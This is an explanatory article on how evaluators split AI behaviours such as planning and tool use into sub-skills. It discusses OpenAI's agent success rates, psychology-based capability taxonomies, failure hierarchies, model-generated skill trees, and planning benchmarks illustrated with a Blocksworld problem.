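# Dividing AI planning, tool use and other complex behaviours into measurable sub-skills

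## What does it mean to split an AI behaviour into sub-skills?

Evaluators often divide a broad AI behaviour, such as planning a project or using software tools, into narrower abilities, called sub-skills, that they can test one at a time. Using tools, for instance, involves choosing the right one, filling in its settings, reading what comes back and noticing when the call has failed. A system may do some of these well and others badly, and a single score for tool use would not show which.

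The idea of splitting an ability into sub-skills is much older than AI. Schools report a pupil's reading and writing separately, and psychologists have argued for over a century about how many distinct abilities an intelligence test measures. AI evaluators use the same method and have the same argument. They also have a new problem, because developers replace their models every few months and change the software around them even more often, so a set of sub-skills that fits this year's systems may not fit next year's.

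### One stream of work, cut two ways

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) provides a good example. The company's researchers give a great deal of work to AI agents, and the paper estimates how often the agents finish it without a person stepping in. For assignments that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For assignments of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35% over the same months.

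OpenAI also sorted the work by kind, which showed a much wider spread in success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs (the long computations in which a model learns from data), 35% when they launched such runs, and 25% when they wrote the code that runs finished models and delivers their answers to users. Broader categories fell in between, with TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* listing 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

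The 46% covers one band of assignment length in one month, so it is not the average of these rates. The 79% and the 25% cover 1 August to 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI divided its researchers' delegated work in two ways, by length and by kind, and neither set of figures adds up to the other. Still, the 46% alone would not show that agents are fairly dependable at watching a training run but fail three times out of four at writing serving code. OpenAI calls this unevenness "jagged". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had used the same word in February for systems that answer expert-level science questions but make mistakes when they count the objects in a picture.

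An average can also mislead because it depends on the mix of work. The overall success rate is the sum of the rates for each kind of work, each multiplied by that kind's share of the assignments. Suppose researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code, and the agents' success rates stayed fixed at 79% and 25%. If one assignment in five is monitoring, the overall rate is 0.2 × 79 + 0.8 × 25, or about 36%. If four in five are monitoring, it is about 68%, nearly double, although the agents have not improved at either kind of work. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise it reported from 23% to 46% does not isolate a change in what the agents can do.

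The rates also depend on who judges success and what they count. OpenAI's previous report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, estimated difficulty by the time a person would need, and excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. The company updated this method before November. In the September analysis, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so a success rate for those tasks that included assisted successes would be more than twice as high as one that excluded them.

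### Tasks, items and what a score is about

OpenAI calls each assignment a task, but test designers need to distinguish tasks from items. A task is a kind of work, such as booking a trip or monitoring a training run, while an item is one problem within a test, with its own right or wrong outcome. A benchmark is a fixed collection of items with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. OpenAI's assignments changed from month to month, so they are not a benchmark and the trend across them is hard to interpret.

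Performance is how often a system succeeds on a given set of test items, so it can change when the items change even if the system does not. Most people want to know about capability, which is what the system is able to do. Evaluators infer capability from performance, and the estimate is meant to apply beyond those items. They do this with statistical models, which can be as simple as a percentage. A capability profile shows one system's estimated levels on several capabilities side by side.

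The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) stated that the field had no widely accepted definition of "capability". It argued that researchers observe only behaviour, meaning what a system outputs in a given context, and form an impression of what the system can do from many such observations. That impression can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Users have found new ways to draw out a model's abilities after its release, such as telling it to think step by step, and a system that gains a web browser can do things it couldn't do before.

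In the glossary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks or functions that a person or system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". This definition is usable, but it only sets the word's meaning within that document and is not evidence that the field agrees on it. The phrase "in specific conditions" also causes most of the difficulty, because two laboratories can test the same model under different conditions and reach different but correct conclusions about what it can do.

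For agents, the conditions include a good deal of software. A model is the trained program, which takes an input such as text and returns an output. An agent is a model that acts over several steps, calling tools and reacting to what they return. The surrounding software, called a harness, makes this possible by supplying prompts, tools and memory and by returning each result to the model for its next step. Bengio and colleagues call this software "scaffolding". An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. When OpenAI's spending on agents jumped in the autumn, the company named changes to the harness as one possible cause, alongside heavier use and a shift to more expensive models.

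### Two agents with the same total

Splitting a behaviour into sub-skills can show that two agents with the same score fail for different reasons. Suppose agents A and B each complete 60 of the same 100 office requests. Agent A tends to pick the wrong tool. For example, it edits the team's shared calendar when asked to move a private appointment. Agent B picks its tools well but loses track when the plan changes. It might learn halfway through arranging a trip that the budget has shrunk, but book the original hotel anyway.

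These agents cannot be told apart by their totals. Suppose someone had labelled each request beforehand, recording whether it calls for a choice among similar tools and whether the plan changes midway.

| What the request involves | Requests | Completed by A | Completed by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One obvious tool, fixed plan | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Several similar tools, fixed plan | 35 | 9 | 31 |
| One obvious tool, changed plan | 35 | 31 | 9 |
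| Several similar tools, changed plan | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| All requests | 100 | 60 | 60 |

The two middle rows separate the agents clearly, with scores of 26% against 89% in one and the reverse in the other. A completes 89% of the changed-plan requests where tools are no obstacle. Across all 45 changed-plan requests it completes only 32, or 71%, because its trouble with tools makes it fail more of the fourth-row requests, which need both abilities. An evaluator who looked only at the pooled figure might wrongly conclude that A is mediocre at following a change of plan. A breakdown works best when the test contains items that need one sub-skill without the other, and real office work does not supply these in convenient numbers.

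### Steps, skills and failures

The table splits behaviour by what a request demands. Evaluators also split it by the steps of a job and by the ways systems fail, and they often switch between these without noticing.

Steps are the easiest to see. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divided the work of developing advanced AI models into six phases: decide what to work on, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The scheme was inspired by O*NET, a long-standing American system for classifying occupations. It is a taxonomy, meaning that broad categories are divided into narrower ones; "run", for example, includes training runs, hardware and serving. In September OpenAI sorted its agents' output by this taxonomy and found that every category had grown since January, though high-level planning was still a minimal share. The 79% and the 25% in the November figures are rates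 for steps in this sense, that is, for pieces of work.

A skill is something a step requires. Monitoring a training run requires the ability to read logs, some knowledge of what normal logs look like, and judgement about when a problem is worth a person's attention. Reading logs matters just as much for analysing an experiment afterwards. Because one step draws on several skills, a low rate on a step does not identify the weak skill. Agents that fail at serving code may program well but know too little about the company's servers, or they may write decent code but skip the testing. Either could explain the 25% rate.

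Skills are also harder to define than steps. The 2024 interim report sorted capabilities in two ways, by the type of data a model handles (text, images, video and so on) and by skills such as knowledge, reasoning and creativity. Bengio conceded there that skills give a more intuitive picture but are hard to define precisely, and that experts often disagree about whether a system has a given skill. To get round this, the report paired each skill with a limitation, for example knowledge with inconsistency and creativity with a tendency to make things up.

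Another way to split a behaviour is by failure. An engineer reads the records of what went wrong and sorts them into types, such as wrong tool, outdated plan, or work reported as finished that contains mistakes. The result is usually a typology, meaning a set of types with no hierarchy. This is often the quickest way to learn something useful, but the resulting percentages are easy to misread because they show each type's share of failures, not how often the agent fails that way. Suppose a wrong tool explains 34 of Agent A's 40 failures, or 85%. A third agent completes 98 requests and fails twice, both times because of a wrong tool. Wrong tools account for 100% of its failures, yet it is far better than A at choosing tools.

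The same type of failure can also have different causes, and not all of them are missing skills. When Agent B books the old hotel, it may never have opened the message about the budget, or it may have read the message and not revised its plan. The harness may also have deleted older messages, including that one, to save space. In that case the model didn't have the information when it made the booking, and testing the model alone would not find the fault.

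Much of the confusion comes from labels that fit all three splits. "Tool choice" can name a moment in a job, an ability, or a heading in a list of errors. Teams also use different names for what may be the same thing, such as "tool selection" and "function choice". Librarians handle this with a thesaurus, a controlled vocabulary that lists preferred terms with their synonyms and their broader, narrower and related terms, but benchmark makers mostly work without one.

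### What people want from a breakdown

Splitting a behaviour into sub-skills is most immediately useful for diagnosis, because different weaknesses need different fixes. The developer of Agent A would try shortening the list of tools or rewriting their descriptions. The developer of Agent B would try making the harness keep the current plan in view.

Using the breakdown to predict performance requires a further assumption. Imagine a second office where plans change constantly. Of 100 requests, 70 have one obvious tool and a changed plan, and each of the other three types in the table accounts for 10. If each agent keeps its success rate for each type of request, Agent A will complete about 75 and Agent B about 37. Based on the original totals, the office would have expected 60 from both. These predictions depend on the rates carrying over to new requests from different people, with different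 tools. An evaluator who calls something a sub-skill, instead of a category of test items, is assuming that they will.

A list of sub-skills also lets test designers find gaps in coverage by counting how many items require each one. If only three of the 100 office requests had involved a changed plan, Agent B's weakness could have lowered its score by at most three points, and its total would have looked excellent. OpenAI's researchers delegate hardly any high-level planning to their agents, so the agents' success rates are weak evidence of how well they plan.

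The last use is comparison between systems, and it is the easiest to get wrong. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's figure was 46%, but the two percentages measure different things. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explained that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by the human working time they represent, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. OpenAI counts successes on the assignments its researchers chose to delegate. Even if the two companies adopted identical categories of work, their figures would not be comparable until they also agreed on what counts as a success.

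## Where do the lists of sub-skills come from?

To list sub-skills, researchers have borrowed categories from human psychology, reused existing lists for occupations and earlier AI systems, sorted the mistakes that agents make, and had language models name the skills behind thousands of test items. Each method limits what can end up on the list. For instance, sorting mistakes will never identify a skill that every system already has.

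### Categories from human psychology

AI researchers who want a ready-made list often start from psychologists' work on human mental abilities, usually the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the model's three levels: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge, memory and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sets out a version with 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones.

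The levels come from patterns in people's test scores. Suppose people who are good at continuing a series of numbers also tend to be good at finding the rule behind a row of shapes, regardless of their vocabulary. Psychologists would take this as evidence that both tests draw on one narrow ability, induction. If induction scores rise and fall with deduction scores, the two belong to a broad ability called fluid reasoning, or solving new problems without relying on learned solutions. People who do well on one broad ability also tend to do better than average on the others, so the model has a general factor at the top. Psychologists find these patterns with a statistical technique called factor analysis. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) traces the model to over a century of these analyses and reports that almost all major clinical intelligence tests moved towards the model's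 design in the late 1990s and 2000s.

Hendrycks and colleagues used the model to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches a well-educated adult across the whole range of mental abilities. They turned the broad abilities into ten components, each worth 10% of a total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. They divided on-the-spot reasoning, which corresponds to fluid reasoning, into deduction, induction, theory of mind (working out what other people think and want), planning and adaptation. To measure the components, they adapted the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. In October 2025 they gave GPT-5 seven of the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning and 57% overall. GPT-4, released in 2023, got none of the ten points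 and 27% overall.

Psychological theory does not determine all of these choices. The 16-ability version includes touch and bodily movement, which Hendrycks and colleagues left out because they wanted to measure a system's mind and not its sensors or motors. It also treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while they count them as two. As a result, memory, including working memory, makes up 30% of their total score and reasoning only 10%. They acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores because a system could score 90% while being unable to store any new memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory, which researchers developed independently of AI, from later decisions about adapting and weighting the tests, and argues that researchers should disclose those decisions.

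Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) draws on a wider range of research, from psychological experiments and brain imaging to studies of patients and computer models of the mind. It lists ten "faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions, which keep behaviour directed at a goal and include planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that need several basic faculties at once.

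In DeepMind's scheme, rebooking a trip after the budget shrinks counts as problem solving. The agent has to understand the message (perception), recall what it knows about the booking (memory), break the job into smaller goals and order the steps (executive functions), and carry them out (reasoning and generation). An evaluator could test each faculty separately to find out why the agent fails. Burnell and colleagues also want evaluators to test the whole job, because they do not think cognitive tests can replace trials of the real workflow.

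These two teams started from much the same science but disagree about what counts as an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the score, while Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind leave it out of their faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Hendrycks's team puts planning under reasoning, while Burnell's puts it under executive functions. They differ more on tool use, which is not one of Hendrycks's ten components. His team regards web search as a workaround that can hide a weak memory. DeepMind's list puts tool use under generation, alongside controlling a robot's body or a computer mouse. Generation covers carrying out an action but not deciding on it, so an agent that chose the wrong calendar to edit could still do well on "tool use" if it made the edit correctly.

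### The Fudan taxonomy

Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University also try to put the abilities in order. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, published in July, divides cognition into 14 domains and 91 sub-skills and arranges the domains in three layers. The "primitive" layer holds perception, attention and memory. The "constructed" layer holds reasoning, emotion, theory of mind and two language domains, one for meaning and one for use in context. The "integrative" layer holds planning and decision-making, metacognition, social reasoning, creativity, cultural competence and moral reasoning.

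The team worked in four phases:

1. They collected the abilities that recur in standard textbooks and handbooks of psychology and neuroscience.
2. Ten research assistants searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for the main theories and tests of each ability over the preceding 50 years. The team used what they found to sharpen the definitions and propose sub-skills.
3. The team kept, merged or dropped each candidate and assigned the remaining domains to layers.
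4. They rewrote the definitions in terms of behaviour that an observer can see in a language model, and compiled a codebook for annotators, the people or models who apply the labels.

They used two criteria to assign the layers. The first is how early an ability develops in humans. Researchers can measure attention and memory in infants, whereas performance on difficult planning problems keeps improving into early adulthood, so planning goes at the top. The second is which abilities depend on which others. A reader has to remember earlier sentences to follow a long passage, so language depends on memory. When the two criteria conflicted, the team gave more weight to the second.

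Fang and colleagues also dropped abilities with no counterpart in a model's behaviour, such as fine motor control. They kept abilities that involve feelings or motives, but only as far as these show in what a model does. They also set rules to stop annotators from mistaking engineering terms for psychological ones. For example, "attention" is also the name of a mathematical operation inside language models, so a paper about that operation does not count as a study of attention in the psychological sense.

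The definitions are unevenly adapted to machines. The Fudan team states that perception in a model means processing input, not biological sensing. But one of the five sub-skills of perception is "sensory signal transduction", which the codebook defines as converting physical inputs into neural activity. The definitions under cultural competence still mention clients and clinical integrity, apparently left over from the literature on health care and social work.

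The order of the layers is a hypothesis. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the way they built the layers does not validate the dependencies they propose. They call for experiments to test them, such as training a model on a lower-layer ability and checking whether a higher-layer one improves. So far, nobody can use the layers to conclude that poor memory causes a model's poor planning.

### Fourteen domains and 15,934 papers

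The Fudan team then used the taxonomy to find out which abilities AI researchers study. They screened 31,505 papers from four leading conferences (ACL, AAAI, ICML and NeurIPS) between 2023 and 2025 and kept 15,934 that were mainly about language models. Three models, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, independently labelled every paper. When the models agreed well enough, the majority label stood. Claude Opus 4.8 decided the labels for the other 8,583 papers, 27% of those screened, after reading the original paper and the three sets of labels.

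The table shows how many papers study each domain directly and how many include it only as background or support. A paper can count towards several domains.

| Layer | Domain | Sub-skills | Direct | Indirect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Perception | 5 | 1,954 | 4,546 |
| Primitive | Attention | 3 | 722 | 344 |
| Primitive | Memory | 4 | 916 | 475 |
| Constructed | Language: meaning | 5 | 3,551 | 2,764 |
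| Constructed | Language: use in context | 7 | 560 | 2,192 |
| Constructed | Reasoning | 5 | 3,388 | 1,126 |
| Constructed | Emotion | 5 | 162 | 35 |
| Constructed | Theory of mind | 6 | 114 | 25 |
| Integrative | Metacognition | 8 | 482 | 285 |
| Integrative | Social reasoning and interaction | 14 | 281 | 80 |
| Integrative | Planning and decision-making | 14 | 2,149 | 1,302 |
| Integrative | Creativity and innovation | 7 | 75 | 14 |
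| Integrative | Cultural competence | 5 | 95 | 34 |
| Integrative | Moral reasoning | 3 | 100 | 34 |

The papers focus mainly on language meaning, reasoning, planning and perception, while six other domains are each studied directly in fewer than 2% of them. The number of sub-skills in a domain has little to do with how many papers study it, because it reflects how finely psychologists have divided the subject rather than how much AI researchers care about it. Social reasoning, for example, has as many sub-skills as planning but about an eighth as many papers.

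In ten of the 14 domains, a single sub-skill appears in at least 90% of the papers that study the domain directly. Fang and colleagues interpret this as research concentrating on a few topics. It could also mean that some labels are so broad that they fit almost any paper, such as "Feature extraction and pattern recognition", which appears in 99.2% of the perception papers. The most common sub-skill in the planning papers is comparing and selecting options, at 93.0%. Putting actions in sequence, which is closer to what builders of agents usually mean by planning, is not among the top three.

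The paper gives one measure of how reliable the labels are. Two experts in cognitive science independently labelled 50 papers, which the team had sampled from all those screened, and their labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.70. Kappa measures the agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which they agree and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, then κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ). For example, two raters who agree 85% of the time when chance would give 50% have a kappa of 0.35 / 0.50, or 0.70. The experts' agreement suggests that trained people can apply the 14 domains fairly consistently. The kappa does not cover the 91 sub-skills, and Fang and colleagues do not report how often the models agreed with the experts, although the models produced every number in the table.

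### Lists made for jobs and for earlier AI

Some lists come from research on work. In 2021 Songül Tolan and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studied which occupations AI might affect. AI benchmarks seldom resemble jobs, so the team used a list of 14 abilities to connect the two. The list draws on research into human and animal cognition as well as AI, and includes memory, visual processing, planning, communication, navigation and social interaction. Annotators followed written instructions to judge which of the abilities each of 59 work tasks inherently requires. The team also linked the abilities to 328 AI benchmarks.

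The Tolan rubric uses 14 abilities to link jobs to AI benchmarks. For example, a job that involves a lot of reading letters and reports requires comprehension, as does a benchmark of questions about short passages. If researchers are working intensively on that benchmark, the job counts as more exposed to AI, even if nobody has built a system to do it. Work on AI and skills at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, draws on the same 14 abilities. The ADeLe scales, which rate how much of each ability a test item demands, also draw on the rubric.

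A list can also come from a survey of earlier research. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) sorts existing tests of agents under five headings: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, which means staying consistent over time. Such a list makes tests easy to find, but its entries depend on what earlier researchers happened to write about, and not all of them are skills. Under environmental interaction, for example, tool use and navigation appear beside "agent architecture", which is how a system is built.

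### Sorting the failures

The lists so far begin with what people or jobs require, but Surge AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, started from the ways models fail. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, built a simulated online shop for computer parts, with customers, orders, support tickets and tools for searching and changing the records. People with customer support experience wrote 150 test items (the paper calls them tasks). Twelve models attempted them in the role of support agents, with identical instructions and no limit on tool calls. A language model marked the results against detailed rubrics written by people. Expert evaluators then sorted the failed attempts by what had gone wrong, and the team grouped the failures into five levels.

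| Level | What it covers | An example failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool use | Calling tools with the right inputs and using the results | To find gold-tier customers with urgent tickets, Nova 1 Pro entered "gold" as a customer's ID |
| 2. Planning and goal formation | Breaking a job into steps and following them | To find buyers of a recalled part, two models typed its name into the product ID field without first looking up the ID |
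| 3. Adaptability | Noticing that an approach has failed and trying another | Three models searched for "Vortex Labs", which the database spells "VortexLabs", and reported that the shop did not carry the graphics cards |
| 4. Groundedness | Staying consistent with the information at hand | Kimi K2 Turbo's instructions gave the date as September 2025, but it searched for orders from August 2024 |
| 5. Common-sense reasoning | Inferring what nobody has spelled out | A customer wanted a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived, but GPT-5 did not class the request as a return |

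In the December 2025 results, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed 61% of the items, and Gemini 3 Pro completed 40%. Ritchie and colleagues report that weaker models failed mostly at levels 1 and 2 and stronger ones at levels 4 and 5. They base this on reading the failed attempts and leave counting the failures at each level to future work, so it isn't yet clear how strong the pattern is.

The examples also show how hard the levels are to separate. Nova 1 Pro entered a loyalty tier in a customer ID field, which is a level 1 failure, and a product name in a product ID field, which is a level 2 failure. The two mistakes look almost the same, but Ritchie's team separates them because the second task required an extra search that the model never planned. Another evaluator could reasonably label both as tool-use failures, which would change the share of "planning failures".

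The order of the levels may be due partly to the method. As Ritchie and colleagues note, a model that cannot search the database never reaches the point where common sense would matter. Its common sense could be poor without showing up in a list of failures. To find out, an evaluator would have to give weak models the search results and test only the inference. Ritchie and colleagues do say that the levels overlap and that progress through them is not strictly linear, and they offer the hierarchy as an aid to diagnosis.

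*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same company, restates the five levels. It also classifies common failures in the shop by type: poor search strategy, not paging through incomplete results, and not exploring all the available tools. These types do not match the levels one to one. For example, poor search strategy could be a failure of planning, adaptability or common sense.

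### Skills named by models

Having experts label tens of thousands of test items by hand is expensive, so several teams use language models instead. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree of abilities for any benchmark, such as the MATH collection of competition mathematics problems, in four stages. First, a language model reads each problem and writes a short phrase for the ability it requires, without mentioning the problem's specific content. A second model converts each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then uses these numbers to group problems with similar phrases, and keeps splitting the groups until each contains a single problem. Finally, a language model works from the bottom up, naming each group by summarising the names of the smaller groups inside it.

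Once the tree exists, evaluators can score a model on every branch. GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems about counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometric relationships. To test whether the branches were useful, Zeng and colleagues created artificial results with known weaknesses, which their method recovered better than two earlier methods in most comparisons. They then generated extra training data aimed at a small model's weaknesses. This data raised the model's accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as data aimed at mathematics in general.

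So the branches help developers find where a model does badly, but their names are less reliable. Zeng and colleagues applied the method to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a branch about inclusive and ethical communication. The branch contained many toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied, so the scores reflected what voters liked rather than the ability the name suggested.

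An earlier method takes skills from worked solutions. Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, had GPT-4o solve 46,000 items from 12 benchmarks step by step and name the skill behind each step at several levels of detail. A question about sheet music might yield "perception", "visual recognition", "symbol identification" and "treble clef recognition". This produced 128,000 different skill names, but only 278 covered at least 100 items. Three models judged 94.1% of the skills in a sample relevant to their items, and people checking a smaller sample accepted 95.7%. But a relevant skill isn't necessarily the one a model lacks when it gets an item wrong. A model that misses a question about harmony may still have read the treble clef correctly.

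Later projects take the skills from other material. *AgenticDataBench* (2026) uses solutions to data science problems, and *CRAFT* (2026) uses the ability that each criterion in a scoring rubric checks. Both build hierarchies by clustering and then use a language model to tidy the result. *AgenticDataBench* needed an extra step because the models sometimes produced an overly general skill that sat beside or below a narrower skill that it covered. *CRAFT* builds its tree one level at a time, with a model writing a shorter and more general list of names at each level. When a dataset already has subject labels, *CRAFT* clusters only within those groups, so people still supply part of the structure.

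A tree that gives each item only one place cannot represent an item that requires two skills. *SkillEval* (2026) started from 13,276 different skill phrases and at first assigned each item only to its main skill. With 100 clusters, 43% had fewer than ten items and ten had none. Allowing several skills per item removed the empty clusters, but 36% still had fewer than ten items. *SkillEval* also found that the neatness of the clusters did not predict how useful they were for diagnosing models.

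The labels are hard to judge. In another *SkillEval* experiment, GPT-4.1-mini compared two sets of labels for each of 600 items, one written with access to the correct solution and one without. It was given each pair in both orders, and for 243 items it either called a tie or changed its answer when the order changed.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) involves people more than the Fudan procedure, which gave disputed cases to a stronger model. Its researchers read a sample of items, drafted categories and had models apply them. They then reviewed the disagreements at the boundaries and rewrote the instructions over several rounds. For the final labels, two models annotated each item and people decided where they differed. This takes more human work, but the hardest cases don't depend on a model's interpretation of a category.

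### Do human categories fit machines?

The psychological lists describe people, and AI systems learn and work differently. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model groups number series with shape puzzles because the same people tend to do well on both, but this may not be true of models. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* lists the open questions: whether the adapted test items measure the same property in machines, whether a score means the same thing for different designs, and whether the systems have comparable memory, tools and prompts. Evidence from human test-takers cannot answer these questions.

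There are signs that categories based on human abilities fit models poorly. Fang and colleagues describe "ability inversion", in which models pass difficult reasoning tests but stumble over counting and simple manipulation of symbols. The studies they cite for this are from 2024, so current models may show it less. They see inversion as a reason to compare models with people, since the comparison makes the odd gaps visible. But it is also evidence against their layers. If abilities in models depended on each other in that order, a model weak in the lower layers should do badly in the higher ones. Burnell and colleagues had to add a category for perceiving text directly, because language models receive text as an input of its own, while people read only through sight or touch.

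Burnell and colleagues reply that they describe what a system can accomplish and make no claim about how it does so. They call their list a starting point, and they expect that some human abilities will not matter for machines and that machines will have abilities people lack. Fang and colleagues say that their layers are not a model of how language models work inside. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so there is nothing else to copy.

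These replies are convincing if the question is whether a system can do everything a person can, because a list of human abilities is then the right checklist, however the machine manages each one. They are much weaker when someone wants to explain a failure. Blaming an agent's poor planning on its weak working memory assumes that the two abilities are connected in the agent as they are in people, and none of the three teams has tested this. Tools make failures even harder to explain because, as Burnell and colleagues point out, a history test measures only the ability to search if the system can look up the answers.

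Lists written by models have the same problem, because the models learned their vocabulary for skills from human writing. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) instead looks for skills inside the model being studied. Its method finds directions along which the model's internal activity varies, and GPT-5 then describes each one in words. For a small model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, GPT-5 described three of the ten directions as symbolic calculus derivations, elementary numeric computation and short arithmetic answers. After training on examples that matched the elementary numeric computation direction, the model averaged 44.8% accuracy on three mathematics tests, compared with 40.7% after training on randomly chosen examples.

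The directions are therefore useful for choosing training data. They may not be skills, though, since "short arithmetic answers" could describe a format as easily as an ability. They are also specific to one model. The researchers had to find a separate set of five for another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and because the two sets have no common scale, they can't be used to tell which model is better at calculus.

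## Which sub-skills make up planning?

Planning is easier to divide into sub-skills than most AI behaviours, because researchers defined it precisely long before language models existed. They have been writing planning programs, called planners, since about 1966, when Shakey, an early mobile robot, needed a way to choose its own actions. In *Software Architecture for Next-Generation AI Planning Systems*, Graef and Georgievski (2021) trace the field to Shakey and describe the kind of problem planners solve.

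A planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is a list of the facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the action can be taken, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal is true, with each action's preconditions true when it is taken.

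A state *s* is a set of facts. An action *a* is allowed in *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, meaning that *s* contains all the action's preconditions. Taking the action produces the state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), which is *s* minus the facts the action makes false, plus the facts it makes true. Classical planning, the simplest version, assumes that the planner knows the whole initial state, that actions always work, and that nothing else changes the world.

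### A problem with four blocks

Blocksworld is a popular test problem in which a hand moves blocks around a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the red block sits on the blue one and the yellow block sits on the orange one. The blue and orange blocks are on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is to get the orange block onto the red one.

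| Step | Action | Why it is allowed | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack yellow from orange | Nothing is on yellow; the hand is empty | The hand holds yellow; nothing is on orange |
| 2 | Put yellow down | The hand holds yellow | Yellow is on the table; the hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Nothing is on orange; the hand is empty | The hand holds orange |
| 4 | Stack orange on red | The hand holds orange; nothing is on red | Orange is on red; the hand is empty |

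The shortest plan has four steps. It takes two steps to remove the yellow block and put it down, which frees the hand to lift the orange block, and two more to move the orange block.

GPT-4 solved this problem in six steps. After putting the yellow block down, it moved the red block from the blue one to the table, then stacked the orange block on the red one. Moving the red block added two unnecessary steps, but the plan is valid because the goal does not specify where the red block should be.

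### What a test can ask about the blocks

When a test asks only for a finished plan, a wrong answer gives little indication of what went wrong. PlanBench therefore tests eight abilities, including checking a plan and replanning after something unexpected happens. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) divided planning into seven abilities and tested them with yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about 13 kinds of problem. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) switched to open-ended questions and added an eighth ability, choosing the next action. The table applies most of these abilities to the four blocks.

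| Ability | Question | Correct answer | What earns the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Which actions are allowed at the start? | Unstack yellow from orange; unstack red from blue | The exact list, with nothing missing or added |
| Progression | What changes if the hand unstacks yellow? | Now true: the hand holds yellow, nothing is on orange. Now false: yellow is on orange, yellow is clear, the hand is empty | Both lists complete |
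| Plan checking | Does "unstack yellow, pick up orange, stack orange on red" work? | No, step 2 fails because the hand is full | ACPBench Hard: the number of the first failing step. PlanBench: the verdict, the step and an unmet precondition |
| Plan generation | How can orange get onto red? | Any valid plan, including the six-step one | The plan runs and reaches the goal |
| Cheapest plan | What is the cheapest way? | The four-step plan | The plan is valid and no plan costs less |
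| Replanning | The hand lifted yellow, but yellow has ended up on red. What now? | Unstack yellow from red, then steps 2 to 4 as before | The new plan works from the changed state |
| Next action | Which action brings the goal closer? | Unstack yellow from orange | The shortest remaining plan becomes one step shorter |
| Justification | Which steps of the six-step plan can go? | Unstacking red and putting it down | The plan still works after the cuts |
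| Reachability | Which fact can never become true? | Red is on top of itself | No sequence of actions makes it true |
| Landmarks | What must become true along the way? | The hand holds orange | No plan can avoid it |

PlanBench also tests whether a model can reuse part of an earlier plan, recognise a goal in a different form, and extend a pattern that runs through several plans. ACPBench includes action reachability, in which the model must identify an action that can never become allowed. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) adds unsolvable problems, such as one whose goal requires the blocks to form a loop.

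Programs mark all these answers, since every problem has a formal description. To mark a plan, a program simply carries out the steps one by one. Marking a landmark is harder. Kokel and colleagues alter the problem so that the goal becomes impossible as soon as the proposed fact comes true, then run a planner on it. If the planner still finds a plan, the fact was avoidable and the answer is wrong.

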